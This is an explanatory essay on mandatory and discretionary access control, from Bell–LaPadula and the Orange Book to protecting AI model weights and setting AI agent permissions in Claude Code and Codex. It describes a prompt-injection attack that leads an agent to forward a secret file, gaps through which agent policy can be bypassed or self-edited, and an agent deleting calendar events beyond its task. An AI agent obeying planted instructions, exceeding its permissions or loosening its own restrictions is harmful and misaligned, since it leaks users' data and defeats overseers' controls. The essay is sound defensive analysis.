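# Mandatory and Discretionary Access Control for AI Model Weights and Agent Permissions

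## What separates mandatory from discretionary access control

Access control determines which people and programs may read, change or run which data. Under discretionary access control, someone with access to a file may choose to pass that access, or the information itself, to others, as when a person shares an online document with a colleague. Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets rules that the system enforces on everyone, and neither users nor the programs they run can change or override them. Even the person who wrote a file cannot share it against those rules.

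The distinction grew out of American military computing. By the late 1960s many people could use one computer at once from remote terminals, and in October 1967 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, convened a task force on protecting classified information in such machines. Bell and LaPadula (1973), working at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, treated the problem mathematically in *Secure Computer Systems* and extended the work in reports up to 1976. In August 1983 the Pentagon included both kinds of control in a standard for rating the security of computer systems.

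The distinction between mandatory and discretionary access control is now central to two problems in AI. The first is protecting model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the people who could leak a copy include the developer's own staff. The second is deciding what an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools, such as reading files, running code or sending email) may do, and whether the agent or its user can widen those permissions later.

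### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

A subject is the active party that asks for access, such as a user, a program or an AI agent. An object is what the subject asks to access, such as a file, a tool or a set of weights. The subject that opens a file is nearly always a program, so Bell and LaPadula treat running programs as "surrogates for the users". Discretionary control fails because people can vet one another but can seldom vet every line of the software that acts in their name.

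An access matrix records a whole system's permissions in a table with a row for each user and a column for each object. Each cell lists the operations the user may perform on the object. A cell can also hold control permission, the right to change other people's entries. *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987) includes a sample matrix in which a manager has no read or write access to anything but can grant access to other people's files. Real matrices are mostly empty, so operating systems store them in pieces, commonly as an access control list attached to each object.

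The US Department of Defense (1985) set out the official definitions of both kinds of access control in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly called the Orange Book. Discretionary access control restricts access according to the identity of subjects and the groups they belong to. It is discretionary because a subject with a permission can pass it "(perhaps indirectly) on to any other subject", unless mandatory rules prevent this. A subject can pass on access indirectly by copying a file's contents somewhere else, which has much the same effect as granting access to the original. Mandatory access control restricts access by comparing the sensitivity of the information, which a label on the object records, with the subject's formal authorisation, or clearance.

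The standard sorts systems into classes, with class D for those that failed evaluation. Classes C1 and C2 require only discretionary control. C2 adds control down to the level of a single user, limits on how access rights spread, and an audit trail that ties actions to individuals. B1 is the first class to require mandatory control. B2, B3 and A1 also require it, and differ mainly in how well the design resists attack and how rigorously its builders can show that it works.

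Classes B1 and above also keep the discretionary requirement. The Department of Defense explains that access to classified information requires both a clearance, which is the mandatory part, and a need to know the information for official duties, which is the discretionary part. Holders of information choose who sees it, but only among people the mandatory policy already allows.

### Why discretionary control leaks

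Jordan illustrates the weakness with two users, an honest one called Doe and a dishonest one called Drake. Suppose that Doe is an analyst with a clearance and that Drake has none. Doe keeps secret data in a file, Doesfile, and has set its access list so that nobody else can read it. Drake has a file called Drakesfile and has given Doe permission to write to it. The matrix looks harmless:

| | Doesfile | Drakesfile |
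|---|---|---|
| **Doe** | read, write | write |
| **Drake** | none | read |

Drake writes a useful utility, hides a few lines in it that copy Doesfile into Drakesfile, and persuades Doe to run it. Security engineers call such a program a Trojan horse. On most systems, a program inherits the access rights of whoever runs it, so the utility can read Doesfile and write to Drakesfile, as Doe can. Drake then reads the copy in Drakesfile. Every step is permitted, and Doe has no reason to suspect anything because the utility also does its job.

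A stricter access list on Doesfile would not have helped, since the list already named only Doe. If Doe controls that list, the hidden code could also have added Drake to it, because the code ran as Doe.

One partial remedy is to give each program a small domain containing only the objects it needs, so that a Trojan horse can reach nothing else. This does not help much when the program's legitimate task involves both the secret file and a place that Drake can read. For very high-threat settings, Jordan advises assuming that unevaluated software contains Trojan horses, and so never relying on discretionary control alone. Discretionary control prevents accidents and stops honest users from browsing each other's files, but stopping a determined attacker requires another barrier.

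### The Bell–LaPadula rules

Mandatory control supplies that barrier by attaching a label, a security marking, to every subject and object and comparing the two. In the Bell–LaPadula model a label has two parts. One is a level from an ordered scale, such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The other is a set of categories, such as projects or subject areas. One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. In symbols:

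(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) exactly when L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

Sometimes neither of two labels dominates the other. Bellovin (2005) gives the example of Pat, who has a Secret clearance for submarines, and Chris, who has a Top Secret clearance for planes. It makes no sense to ask whose clearance is higher. Pat cannot read Top Secret submarine files, and Chris cannot read any submarine files.

The model describes the state of a system at any moment by the accesses in progress, the access matrix and the labels. A state is secure when every access in progress passes three tests, which McLean, in *Reasoning About Security Models*, restates from the 1976 version:

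- **Simple security property.** A subject may read an object only if the subject's clearance dominates the object's label. The usual shorthand is "no reading up".
- **\*-property** (pronounced "star property"). This test uses the subject's current level, which may be lower than its clearance but never higher. To read an object, the current level must dominate the object's label. To add to an object without reading it, the object's label must dominate the current level. To read and write at once, the two must be equal. The shorthand is "no writing down".
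- **Discretionary security property.** The access matrix must also list that kind of access for that subject and that object.

Someone with a Secret clearance can write an unclassified memo by lowering their current level to unclassified. They cannot read Secret files until they raise it again.

The ban on writing down makes sense as a restriction on users' software. It would make little sense as a restriction on the users themselves, whom the government has already vetted and who could repeat a secret in conversation anyway. Because the ban is meant to restrict software, no program may be able to bypass the comparison of labels. A 1972 study for the US Air Force called the component that enforces the rules a "reference monitor" and set conditions that the Department of Defense later adopted: nobody can tamper with it, every access goes through it, and it is small enough for people to analyse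 and test completely.

Jordan then gives the system two levels, sensitive and non-sensitive. Doe and Doesfile are sensitive, while Drake and Drakesfile are non-sensitive. When Doe starts Drake's utility again, it takes on Doe's identity and level. The system lets it read Doesfile because the levels match and the matrix permits it. The utility then tries to write to Drakesfile. The matrix permits this too, but the reference monitor refuses because a sensitive subject may not write to a non-sensitive object.

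Adding Drake to the access list for Doesfile doesn't help either, because the simple security property stops Drake from reading a sensitive file whatever the list contains. If Doe instead runs the utility at the non-sensitive level, it can write to Drakesfile but cannot read Doesfile.

However, the label rules cannot separate users who share a label. If Drake had held the same label as Doe, the copy would have succeeded, because only the access matrix restricts access between users with the same label. Narrower categories reduce this exposure but create more labels to administer. Hidden channels, such as signals in a program's use of processor time, can also carry information past the rules. The rules protect only secrecy, so guarding data against corruption requires separate integrity labels.

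### Who may change the labels

In practice, labels can change and some subjects are exempt from the rules, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. Declassification, the authorised release of information to a lower level, is one example. An official who releases a Secret report to the public needs a program that reads at one level and writes at a lower one, which the \*-property forbids. The Bell–LaPadula model permits this by applying the \*-property only to a designated set of subjects. Subjects outside that set are called trusted subjects and may write to lower levels.

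Bell, in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, traces trusted subjects to a MITRE prototype of a secure Unix operating system, where the original form of the \*-property proved too simple for practical use. Because trusted subjects are exempt from the \*-property, the reference monitor would allow the write to Drakesfile if Drake hid the copying code inside one.

In 1987 McLean, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, showed that Bell and LaPadula's tests for a secure state don't protect data if the labels can change freely. Bell and LaPadula had proved the Basic Security Theorem, which says that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every operation leads from one secure state to another. McLean's counterexample was System Z, an imaginary system with a secure starting state and a single operation. Whenever a subject requests any access to any object, System Z lowers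 every subject and object to the lowest level, writes the permission into the access matrix, and grants the request. The resulting state passes all three tests, because nobody can read up or write down when every label is equal, and the matrix lists each access in progress, but anyone can read anything.

McLean concluded that the model was inadequate because a definition based only on states cannot rule out bad transitions between them. McLean also believed that System Z disproved the Orange Book's claim that the \*-property is enough to stop Trojan horses.

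Under McLean's own repair, a step that opens a new access may not change any label, and a step that changes a label may not leave in progress an access that the new label would forbid. These conditions exclude System Z but allow a slower version, in which someone lowers a file's label while nobody has the file open and then reads it. McLean admitted this, calling the treatment of label changes too cavalier in both formulations because neither included a security officer responsible for them.

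Bell replied in 1988 that McLean had judged the model by the wrong standard. He considered a model an abstraction that helps engineers analyse a design, as Newton's laws help astronomers analyse planetary motion, and he had never claimed that this one captured more than three facets of security. Designers who dislike System Z's operation can forbid it by adding a principle called tranquility. Strong tranquility prevents object labels from changing once the system has started, while weak tranquility allows changes only at the explicit request of a subject with the authority to make them.

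Bell also described a customer who would want the operation. Military observers carry a computer into the field, and the specification calls for destroying all sensitive information if the enemy is about to capture the computer. The machine overwrites every file and then relabels the files as unclassified. According to Bell, many officially accredited systems had this function.

McLean had already rejected tranquility as a defence because it does not appear in the 1976 definition, one of the 1976 rules violates it, and a model that allowed no exceptions to it would be too confining to use. Bell answered that the principle appears in the 1973 report and that the later rules for changing labels follow its weak form. McLean and Bell differ over what a model is for, and Bell's field computer example is a fair reason not to ban mass downgrading outright. But Bell agrees that a system that allows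 mass downgrading meets the model's definition of security, which is the important point for anyone running a real system. Comparing labels protects nothing if the wrong subject can rewrite them, and weak tranquility works only once someone has settled who has the authority to change labels.

The policy administrator is whoever may change the mandatory rules or the labels. The Department of Defense covers this role in requirements outside the formal model. Nobody may store data under a lower label without authorisation. From class B1 upward, an authorised user must supply the label for any incoming unlabelled data, and the system must be able to log the choice. B2 systems separate the functions of operators and administrators, and at B3 administrators must take a distinct, auditable step before they can exercise security powers. According to the glossary, enforcement still depends on administrators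 entering the right information, such as a user's clearance.

### Five questions for any system

Labels can also be used outside the military. IBM's *Mandatory access control (MAC)* describes labels that pair a business level, such as Restricted, Confidential or Internal, with categories such as Project A and Project B. SELinux, which the US National Security Agency released for the Linux operating system in 2000, departs further from Bell–LaPadula by attaching a type to every process and file and using a central policy that lists what each type of process may do to each type of file. The policy can keep a hijacked web server from accessing users' mail even when the server runs with full administrator rights. The ordinary permissions that file owners set still apply.

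A definition that depends on clearances does not fit systems like SELinux well. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes as SP 800-53, takes another approach and defines both controls by what a subject may do once it has access. Control AC-3(3), on mandatory access control, lists five things that the policy must prevent. Control AC-3(4), on discretionary access control, covers policies that permit at least one of nearly the same five. As questions, they run:

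1. May a subject that has access pass the information on to subjects or objects without authorisation for it?
2. May it grant its privileges to other subjects?
3. May it change the labels on subjects, objects or the system?
4. May it choose the labels for objects that it creates or modifies?
5. May it change the rules that govern access?

Under a mandatory policy, the answer to all five questions is no, and the system enforces this uniformly. If any answer is yes, the policy is discretionary. A system can run both kinds at once, with the mandatory policy taking precedence. A subject may then share freely with others at its own level but not with those below it.

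NIST's wording does not tie mandatory control to military classification levels, and NIST expressly drops the older requirement that discretionary control be based on identity. Tenable's *AC 3(3)*, a security vendor's copy of earlier NIST guidance, states that mandatory control is not limited to historical uses such as Bell–LaPadula.

Access control can be discretionary under these questions even when a central office sets the permissions. Suppose only a company's IT department can edit access lists. Employees cannot grant privileges or change the rules, but an employee who can read a file can also paste its contents into a new file in a shared folder. The answer to the first question is therefore yes, and Drake's utility would work there as well as it did against Doe.

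NIST also allows an organisation to designate trusted subjects, which are exempt from some or all of the five constraints and should receive only the minimum privileges their work requires. The answers can therefore differ between subjects in the same system, so anyone applying the questions has to ask them about administrators and exempt programs as well as ordinary users. The answers also hold only inside the system. NIST warns that keeping the constraints in effect may require additional measures once information has left the system's control.

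## How system-enforced policy protects model weights

Suppose a researcher at an AI company has permission to read a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. The researcher copies it to a personal storage account and sends a friend the link. Discretionary control does not prevent this, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. The company can later cancel the researcher's access, but the friend still has the weights.

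To stop the researcher, the company has to restrict everyone who can access the weights and every program they run. Someone with read access must not be able to move the weights to an unapproved place or share that access with a colleague. They also must not be able to relabel the weights, save a compressed copy as an ordinary file, or edit the rules that forbid these actions. These restrictions come from applying NIST's five questions to model weights.

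### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company protected its model weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 is a tier in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for this tier. It does not sort them into mandatory and discretionary, but a reader can do so using NIST's questions.

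Under two-party control, any employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification, and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. The control is mandatory in that the system imposes this procedure on every employee and an approved researcher cannot pass the permission to a colleague, who would need a separate approval. However, the approver still chooses whom to let in, and a careless or colluding approver could admit someone who should not have access. NIST suggests rotating the approver's duties to make collusion harder. Two-party control also governs only entry, so an approved researcher could copy the weights and keep the copy after the permission expired.

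Limits on outbound bandwidth restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Because weights are so large, a thief needs either a long time or a conspicuous amount of traffic to copy them, and Anthropic's security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. Of Anthropic's measures, these limits come closest to a mandatory rule against passing information on, because they apply regardless of the sender's permissions. But they restrict only the quantity of data, whereas a strict mandatory policy would stop even a small file from reaching an unauthorised destination. In 2025 Anthropic called the limits preliminary. It expected to lower them until stealing weights before detection became very difficult, and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

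Anthropic also uses allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run on company devices. This would probably have stopped Drake's utility, although Anthropic claims only that the control, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". It does little to stop a researcher from leaking a checkpoint on purpose, because an approved web browser can also upload files. Allowlisting is mandatory only if employees can't approve their own software, because otherwise they could change the rules that govern them.

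None of these three controls determines how the system labels a new file made from the weights, such as a compressed version. Anthropic restricts where sensitive data may be stored, which helps only if the new file stays in one of those places. To protect the rules, Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. It also requires a cryptographic signature on each change and assigns critical code to designated teams. Without such protection, a single engineer might be able to switch off two-party control. Anthropic said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Each exempt person or program works like a trusted subject, so the controls depend on how trustworthy and secure those people and programs are.

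### Whom the commitments cover

Anthropic's commitment covers criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and state-sponsored attackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. It also covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people with neither persistent nor temporary access to systems that process weights. Insiders who have persistent access, or who can request temporary access, count as "sophisticated" regardless of skill and are out of scope. The commitment therefore doesn't cover the researcher with the checkpoint, although two-party control and the bandwidth limits would still make the theft harder.

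This is a serious gap because discretionary control cannot restrain people with legitimate access. Anthropic excludes targeted attacks by states on the grounds that the model should not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. That reasoning does not extend to a lone employee, who could publish the weights for anyone to use. When it announced the measures, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, so it treated their exclusion as a limit of this tier rather than a permanent position.

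It is less clear whether the commitment covers attacks by staff at the companies that run Anthropic's data centres, some of whom may administer the machines that store the weights. It could cover them, because Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams without excluding teams at its own suppliers, and lists attacks on cloud providers among the threats it considered. But an administrator with persistent access to those machines could also count as a sophisticated insider, which would put them out of scope. This second reading is harder to support because the scope list refers to "internal employees", and a supplier's staff are not Anthropic's employees.

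Anthropic requires partners to implement equivalent controls, including role-based access, audit logs and protections against insider threats. This suggests that it considers the risk from suppliers' staff. But under a contract, the supplier must enforce the policy, and Anthropic's own systems may be unable to enforce it on someone who controls the machine. A technical solution would have to keep the weights unreadable even to that person.

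### The SL5 draft standard

Work on such solutions builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, RAND's researchers mapped 38 ways to attack an AI developer and defined five security levels. They considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to sophisticated state operations. The institute hosts a task force that is developing a standard for the highest level, SL5. It states that current best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach that level.

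Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work, up to $1 billion to spend and state-level infrastructure. The acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, though inclusion does not imply endorsement. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to.

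The central measure is the weight enclave, an isolated network inside a single building. It holds the most sensitive models and the systems that need direct access to them. The enclave sits within a larger company network that has no outside connection. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. A hardware device caps the rate at which data can leave. Data too large to transfer under the cap must travel on encrypted physical media.

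The draft also assigns every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Staff at all levels fill in a background disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and those at SenL-4 and SenL-5 also have interviews. Employees must report foreign contacts from SenL-3 up, give notice of travel from SenL-4 up, and at SenL-5 accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

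The draft's sensitivity levels resemble the clearances in the Bell–LaPadula model, but it does not require computers to compare a person's level with a label on each file. It applies the levels through guarded doors, contracts and approvals. For example, dual authorisation requires two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to approve an operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues recommend enforcing this technically, such as by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

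The enclave nevertheless enforces much of what NIST's definition of mandatory control requires. A researcher inside it cannot install a file-sharing program or send out a terabyte of data, whatever their permissions. Because the enclave's boundary treats all outgoing data alike, a compressed copy of the weights gets the same protection as the original, and the boundary in effect serves as a label. However, model outputs have to cross the boundary, and each may carry some information about the weights to a less protected place. This amounts to declassification, and the hardware cap limits how much can occur.

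Even with signed code, an attacker might combine approved operations that are harmless alone but leak data together. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's firmware check the order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that have passed a check for such leaks. They also want AI chips that can deny the host computer access, even when an administrator controls that computer, which would help guard against data centre staff. Current commercial chips fall short because memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relies on the host's processor, and vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against.

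*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found support for this hardware work among more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. They ranked hardware protection for weights, code and data in use fourth in importance among AI security priorities, and a tamper-resistant module for weights eighth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from the agenda, though the services it names are mainly auditing, testing and agent monitoring.

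### What the government baselines require

The draft adds to NIST's catalogue of controls. Its access-control chapter specifies AC-3(2) (dual authorisation) and AC-4 (information flow enforcement), but not AC-3(3), which NIST calls mandatory access control. The chapter's flow rules also require incoming data to wait in a separate staging area until it passes screening for malicious content. The limits on outgoing weights are in the chapter on protecting communications.

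The baselines that SL5 builds on do not include mandatory access control either. Thiergart and colleagues plan to base the full version on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security requirements for cloud services that hold classified information. The *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) from DISA, the Pentagon's information technology agency, bases this level on high confidentiality and high integrity. It leaves the choice of controls to a government-wide instruction from CNSS (2022), the committee responsible for national security systems. None of the instruction's baselines include mandatory access control. The instruction adds discretionary access control at every level of confidentiality and integrity, on the grounds that some users' data should not be shared with everyone who has access to the same system.

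FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, from the federal programme that assesses cloud services, also includes AC-4 (information flow enforcement) in its baselines but not AC-3(3) (mandatory access control). myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*, an unofficial compilation, lists dual authorisation and discretionary access control for Impact Level 6 but omits mandatory access control.

Classified systems may still use mandatory control, since CNSS allows organisations to add any control when they adapt a baseline. But SL5 will not inherit the requirement automatically, so a company could follow the draft and its baselines without any system that labels files and enforces rules based on those labels. Its weights would then depend on the enclave for protection, and its other secrets would have less protection.

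The company would also administer its own policy. It would decide which models need SL5 protection, which operations need two approvals and how low to set the bandwidth cap. Its chief security officer or a site security manager would certify the facilities, which a government authority would normally do. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Researchers who handle checkpoints would have to follow the mandatory rules, but the company's leaders could decide how far the rules apply to themselves.

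### Bandwidth and the size of a secret

Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the bandwidth cap and leave each company to set one according to the size of its models and the threats it faces. The calculations below are illustrative. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 1 megabyte per second it takes a million seconds to send, about 11.6 days. At 100 bits per second it takes 8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, about 2,500 years. The same rates have a very different effect on small secrets:

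| What leaks | At 1 megabyte per second | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | about 2,500 years | about 250,000 years |
| Research notes, 10 kilobytes | 0.01 seconds | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| Encryption key, 256 bits | 0.00003 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 4.3 minutes |

The slower rates in the table come from the Orange Book's guideline on covert (hidden) channels. The guideline classifies a channel faster than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Channels slower than 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings. Even 100 bits per second is too slow to threaten the weights themselves, but a channel slow enough to be acceptable can still leak an encryption key, and anyone who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key to decrypt them.

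The SL5 draft makes such encrypted copies more common because it requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on physical media. Someone who steals a drive could wait for its key to leak, so the draft emphasises dual authorisation for operations on keys and requires AI chips to store their keys where the host computer cannot read them. Covert channels, such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, can also bypass the network cap, so the draft calls for the enclave's computers to be kept in shielded racks.

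A cap on all outgoing data cannot go as low as the Orange Book's limits for covert channels, because the model has to send out useful work. At 100 bits per second, a model could send about 12 characters of plain text a second, too little for even one busy user. At 1 megabyte per second, it could serve 5,000 users at 200 characters a second each, but a thief who took over the whole connection could remove a terabyte in less than two weeks unless someone noticed. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave. To reduce those outputs, they suggest summarising results inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves.

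Bandwidth limits do not protect algorithmic insights, which are ideas about how to build or train a model more efficiently. An insight may fit on a page of notes, and a researcher who understands it can leave the building with it without copying anything. The Bell–LaPadula rules had the same limit because they restricted software, not conversation. The assets to protect under SL5 include research that could help a rival build comparable models, but much of that research takes place outside the weight enclaves, where people need to experiment. Vetting, separation between projects and restrictions on former employees can reduce leaks of ideas, though these measures rely mostly on people keeping their promises.

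### The cost to research

The rules that slow down a thief also slow down legitimate work. Training one model across several sites means exchanging updates that can be as large as the weights, and a cap that limits a thief to one terabyte every 11.6 days also limits the training run to that rate. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules. They suggest carrying updates between sites on physical media once a day, but call the idea speculative. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, so they too would have to work inside the enclave and submit every program for testing and signing.

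To reduce the burden, the draft applies the strictest rules only to a small area. Outside the enclaves, staff may try out code that has not passed full human review, and AI-written experiments run in confined environments with limited privileges. Companies would not have to adopt the rules immediately, since the task force wants them to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is building prototype data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. These should provide better evidence of the burden than the draft can. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its stricter code reviews did not significantly slow its engineers, but its controls were much lighter than SL5's.

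Strict controls may also keep out people whose access makes AI safer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede outside evaluations that are critical to safety. Some evaluators only need to send questions to a model, which the enclave's boundary allows. Those who need to examine the weights would have to work inside the enclave under escort or go through the company's vetting, and the company they are evaluating would decide whether to admit them.

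## Who sets an AI agent's permissions

An AI agent usually works with the rights of the person who runs it. A user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar may have to let it read and delete every other entry as well. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes current agents as having either full access to a service or none.

An agent that inherits its user's rights has the same problem as Drake's utility, which could read Doe's secret file because Doe could. Instead of writing a program, Drake can now email Doe an instruction to forward Doesfile and wait for Doe's agent to read it. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent treats text planted in its input as an instruction from Doe. The access rules permit every step, because Doe may read Doesfile and send email, and the agent has the same rights. A company could inspect Drake's utility before installing it, but nobody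 can inspect every message and web page before an agent reads it.

Agents can also misuse inherited rights even when no attacker is involved. In one of Sharma and Grossman's examples, a user asks an agent to find room on the calendar for a meeting, and the agent deletes existing events to make room.

### Instruction and enforcement

Telling an agent to ignore planted instructions may help, but it is not access control. Rules in the prompt and habits learned in training depend on the agent to follow them, and nothing else enforces them if planted text causes the agent to stop. A reference monitor avoids this weakness because it checks each request from outside the program that makes it.

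Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, check permissions outside the model. In Claude Code, the program that runs the model enforces the permission rules. Anthropic explains that written instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users have to change the permission mode through the program's controls, because asking Claude in conversation does not work.

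Claude Code's auto mode falls between instruction and enforcement. A second model, the classifier, reviews most shell commands and network requests before they run. When Claude Code itself calls the classifier, it withholds the contents of files and web pages, so text planted there cannot reach the classifier directly. The classifier still relies on judgement, though, and Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. If a user says "don't push", the classifier will block attempts to upload code, but it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, and the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long one. Anthropic advises users who need a hard guarantee to add a deny rule.

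### Four possible setters

Someone still has to decide what an outside check should allow. The user knows the purpose of the task and can see that booking a flight does not require last year's card statements. But users may not understand what a shell command will do. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* that people who face many confirmation requests start approving them without careful thought. Anthropic recommends auto mode partly to reduce fatigue from these requests. By November 2026 it had made auto mode the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

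The agent has the most information about its next step, but it can misread what the user wants and is directly exposed to planted instructions. AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's access control system, includes a mode called YOLO in which a language model identifies the permission the agent lacks and grants it, and the agent then retries. They consider this mode insecure, apart from the log it leaves, and suggest it for experiments or for cases where auditing is enough.

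An agent's developer knows the agent's tools and how they typically fail, and can correct a rule for every customer at once. But the developer does not know which of a customer's servers are trustworthy or which files are confidential. Claude Code's classifier treats unfamiliar systems as external, so it may block routine work until an administrator lists the company's own systems.

The organisation that deploys the agent knows which data is sensitive and what its contracts require. It rarely knows the details of a particular task, so its rules may block legitimate work or fail to cover unforeseen cases.

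NIST's five questions separate these arrangements. The answers below are for users and their agents, and assume that a developer or organisation has locked its rules:

| Setter | Pass information on? | Grant privileges? | Change or choose labels? | Change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User** | yes | the user can | the user can | the user can |
| **Agent** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Developer** | yes, unless rules restrict where data goes | no | no | no |
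| **Organisation** | yes, unless rules restrict where data goes | no | no | no |

Permissions that a user sets are discretionary, although they still bind an agent that cannot change them. Locked rules set by a developer or an organisation can be mandatory only if they also stop the agent from sending what it has read to an unauthorised place. Restricting the agent to an approved list of tools does not prevent this.

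### Agents that create other agents

Many agents divide a job among sub-agents. If an agent that is allowed to read a folder gives a sub-agent the same permission, this is discretionary control in the Orange Book's sense, because a subject with a permission chooses to pass it to another subject. The Orange Book's definition also covers indirect passing, such as when the agent pastes the folder's contents into the instructions of a sub-agent that has no permission to read the folder.

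In auto mode, Claude Code applies the same rules to a sub-agent's actions as to its parent's, and ignores any permission mode in the sub-agent's own configuration. A classifier reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, and reviews the sub-agent's work and report at the end. If the classifier flags the report, the parent still receives it, with a warning. The classifier also reviews messages between agents, but by default it allows messages between agents in the same session, so information can still spread.

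Predicting which rights could result from a system's grants may be impossible. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied access matrices that change over time. In their model, a command checks whether certain rights are in the matrix and, if so, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes subjects and objects. They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that did not already hold it, and proved that no algorithm can answer this for every such system.

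The proof uses an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of computation. Rights in the cells stand for symbols on the machine's tape, and commands stand for its steps. The right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine will do so. Because the tape must be able to grow, the construction needs an unlimited supply of new subjects or objects. If the number of subjects and objects is fixed, the matrix has only finitely many possible states, and a program could in principle check them all.

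An agent that can create any number of sub-agents removes that limit. Particular systems may still be easy to analyse. For example, if the first agent's rights are fixed and no command can give a sub-agent a right that its parent lacks, then no descendant can hold more rights than the first agent. Designers can get this guarantee by restricting delegation, but if they allow arbitrary delegation, they cannot rely on a general-purpose checker to find the leaks.

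### Claude Code and Codex

The user and the organisation share control of both coding agents. The table below uses Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Managed configuration* from mid-2026. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a program can reach.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| **What users may change** | permission mode; rules that allow, deny or require asking | sandbox mode, approval policy, network access |
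| **What administrators can lock** | permission rules; whether auto mode and bypass mode are available | permitted sandbox modes and approval policies; forbidden commands; unreadable files |
| **What happens in a conflict** | the administrator's rule wins, and a deny rule at any level beats an allow rule | Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user; the strictest command rule wins |
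| **Whether the agent can edit its settings** | with approval from the user or classifier; without approval in bypass mode | not in the project's `.codex` folder under the default sandbox |

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking, then allow rules, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. Users can tighten their employer's policy but not loosen it. To get something close to mandatory control, an administrator has to combine several settings. One makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and projects, and others disable auto mode and bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission checks. Even then, a user in manual mode can approve an action that no rule covers.

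Where the policy is stored also affects who controls it. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, administrators can deliver it from a central server, through device-management software or in a system file. On Windows, Claude Code also accepts a policy from a user-editable part of the registry, but normally only if it finds none in the other places. An organisation that relied on this fallback would let users change their own restrictions.

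In Codex, users cannot override an administrator's requirements. They can change the managed defaults during a session, but Codex restores them at the next launch. An administrator's command rules can forbid a command or require approval for it, but cannot allow one. OpenAI uses these controls itself, requiring Codex to stay inside the sandbox and to get approval before contacting unfamiliar websites.

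However, if Codex fails to download the requirements from OpenAI's service and has no valid saved copy, it runs without them. Administrators can avoid relying on the download by also installing a requirements file on each machine.

An agent that can edit its own settings may be able to change the rules that restrict it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier must approve changes to the settings folder even if a user's rule allows them. In manual mode, the user decides and can approve such edits for a whole session. Codex's default sandbox blocks changes to the `.codex` folder outright, but its full-access mode removes the sandbox. An administrator therefore has to disable the bypass and full-access modes to answer NIST's fifth question with a firm no.

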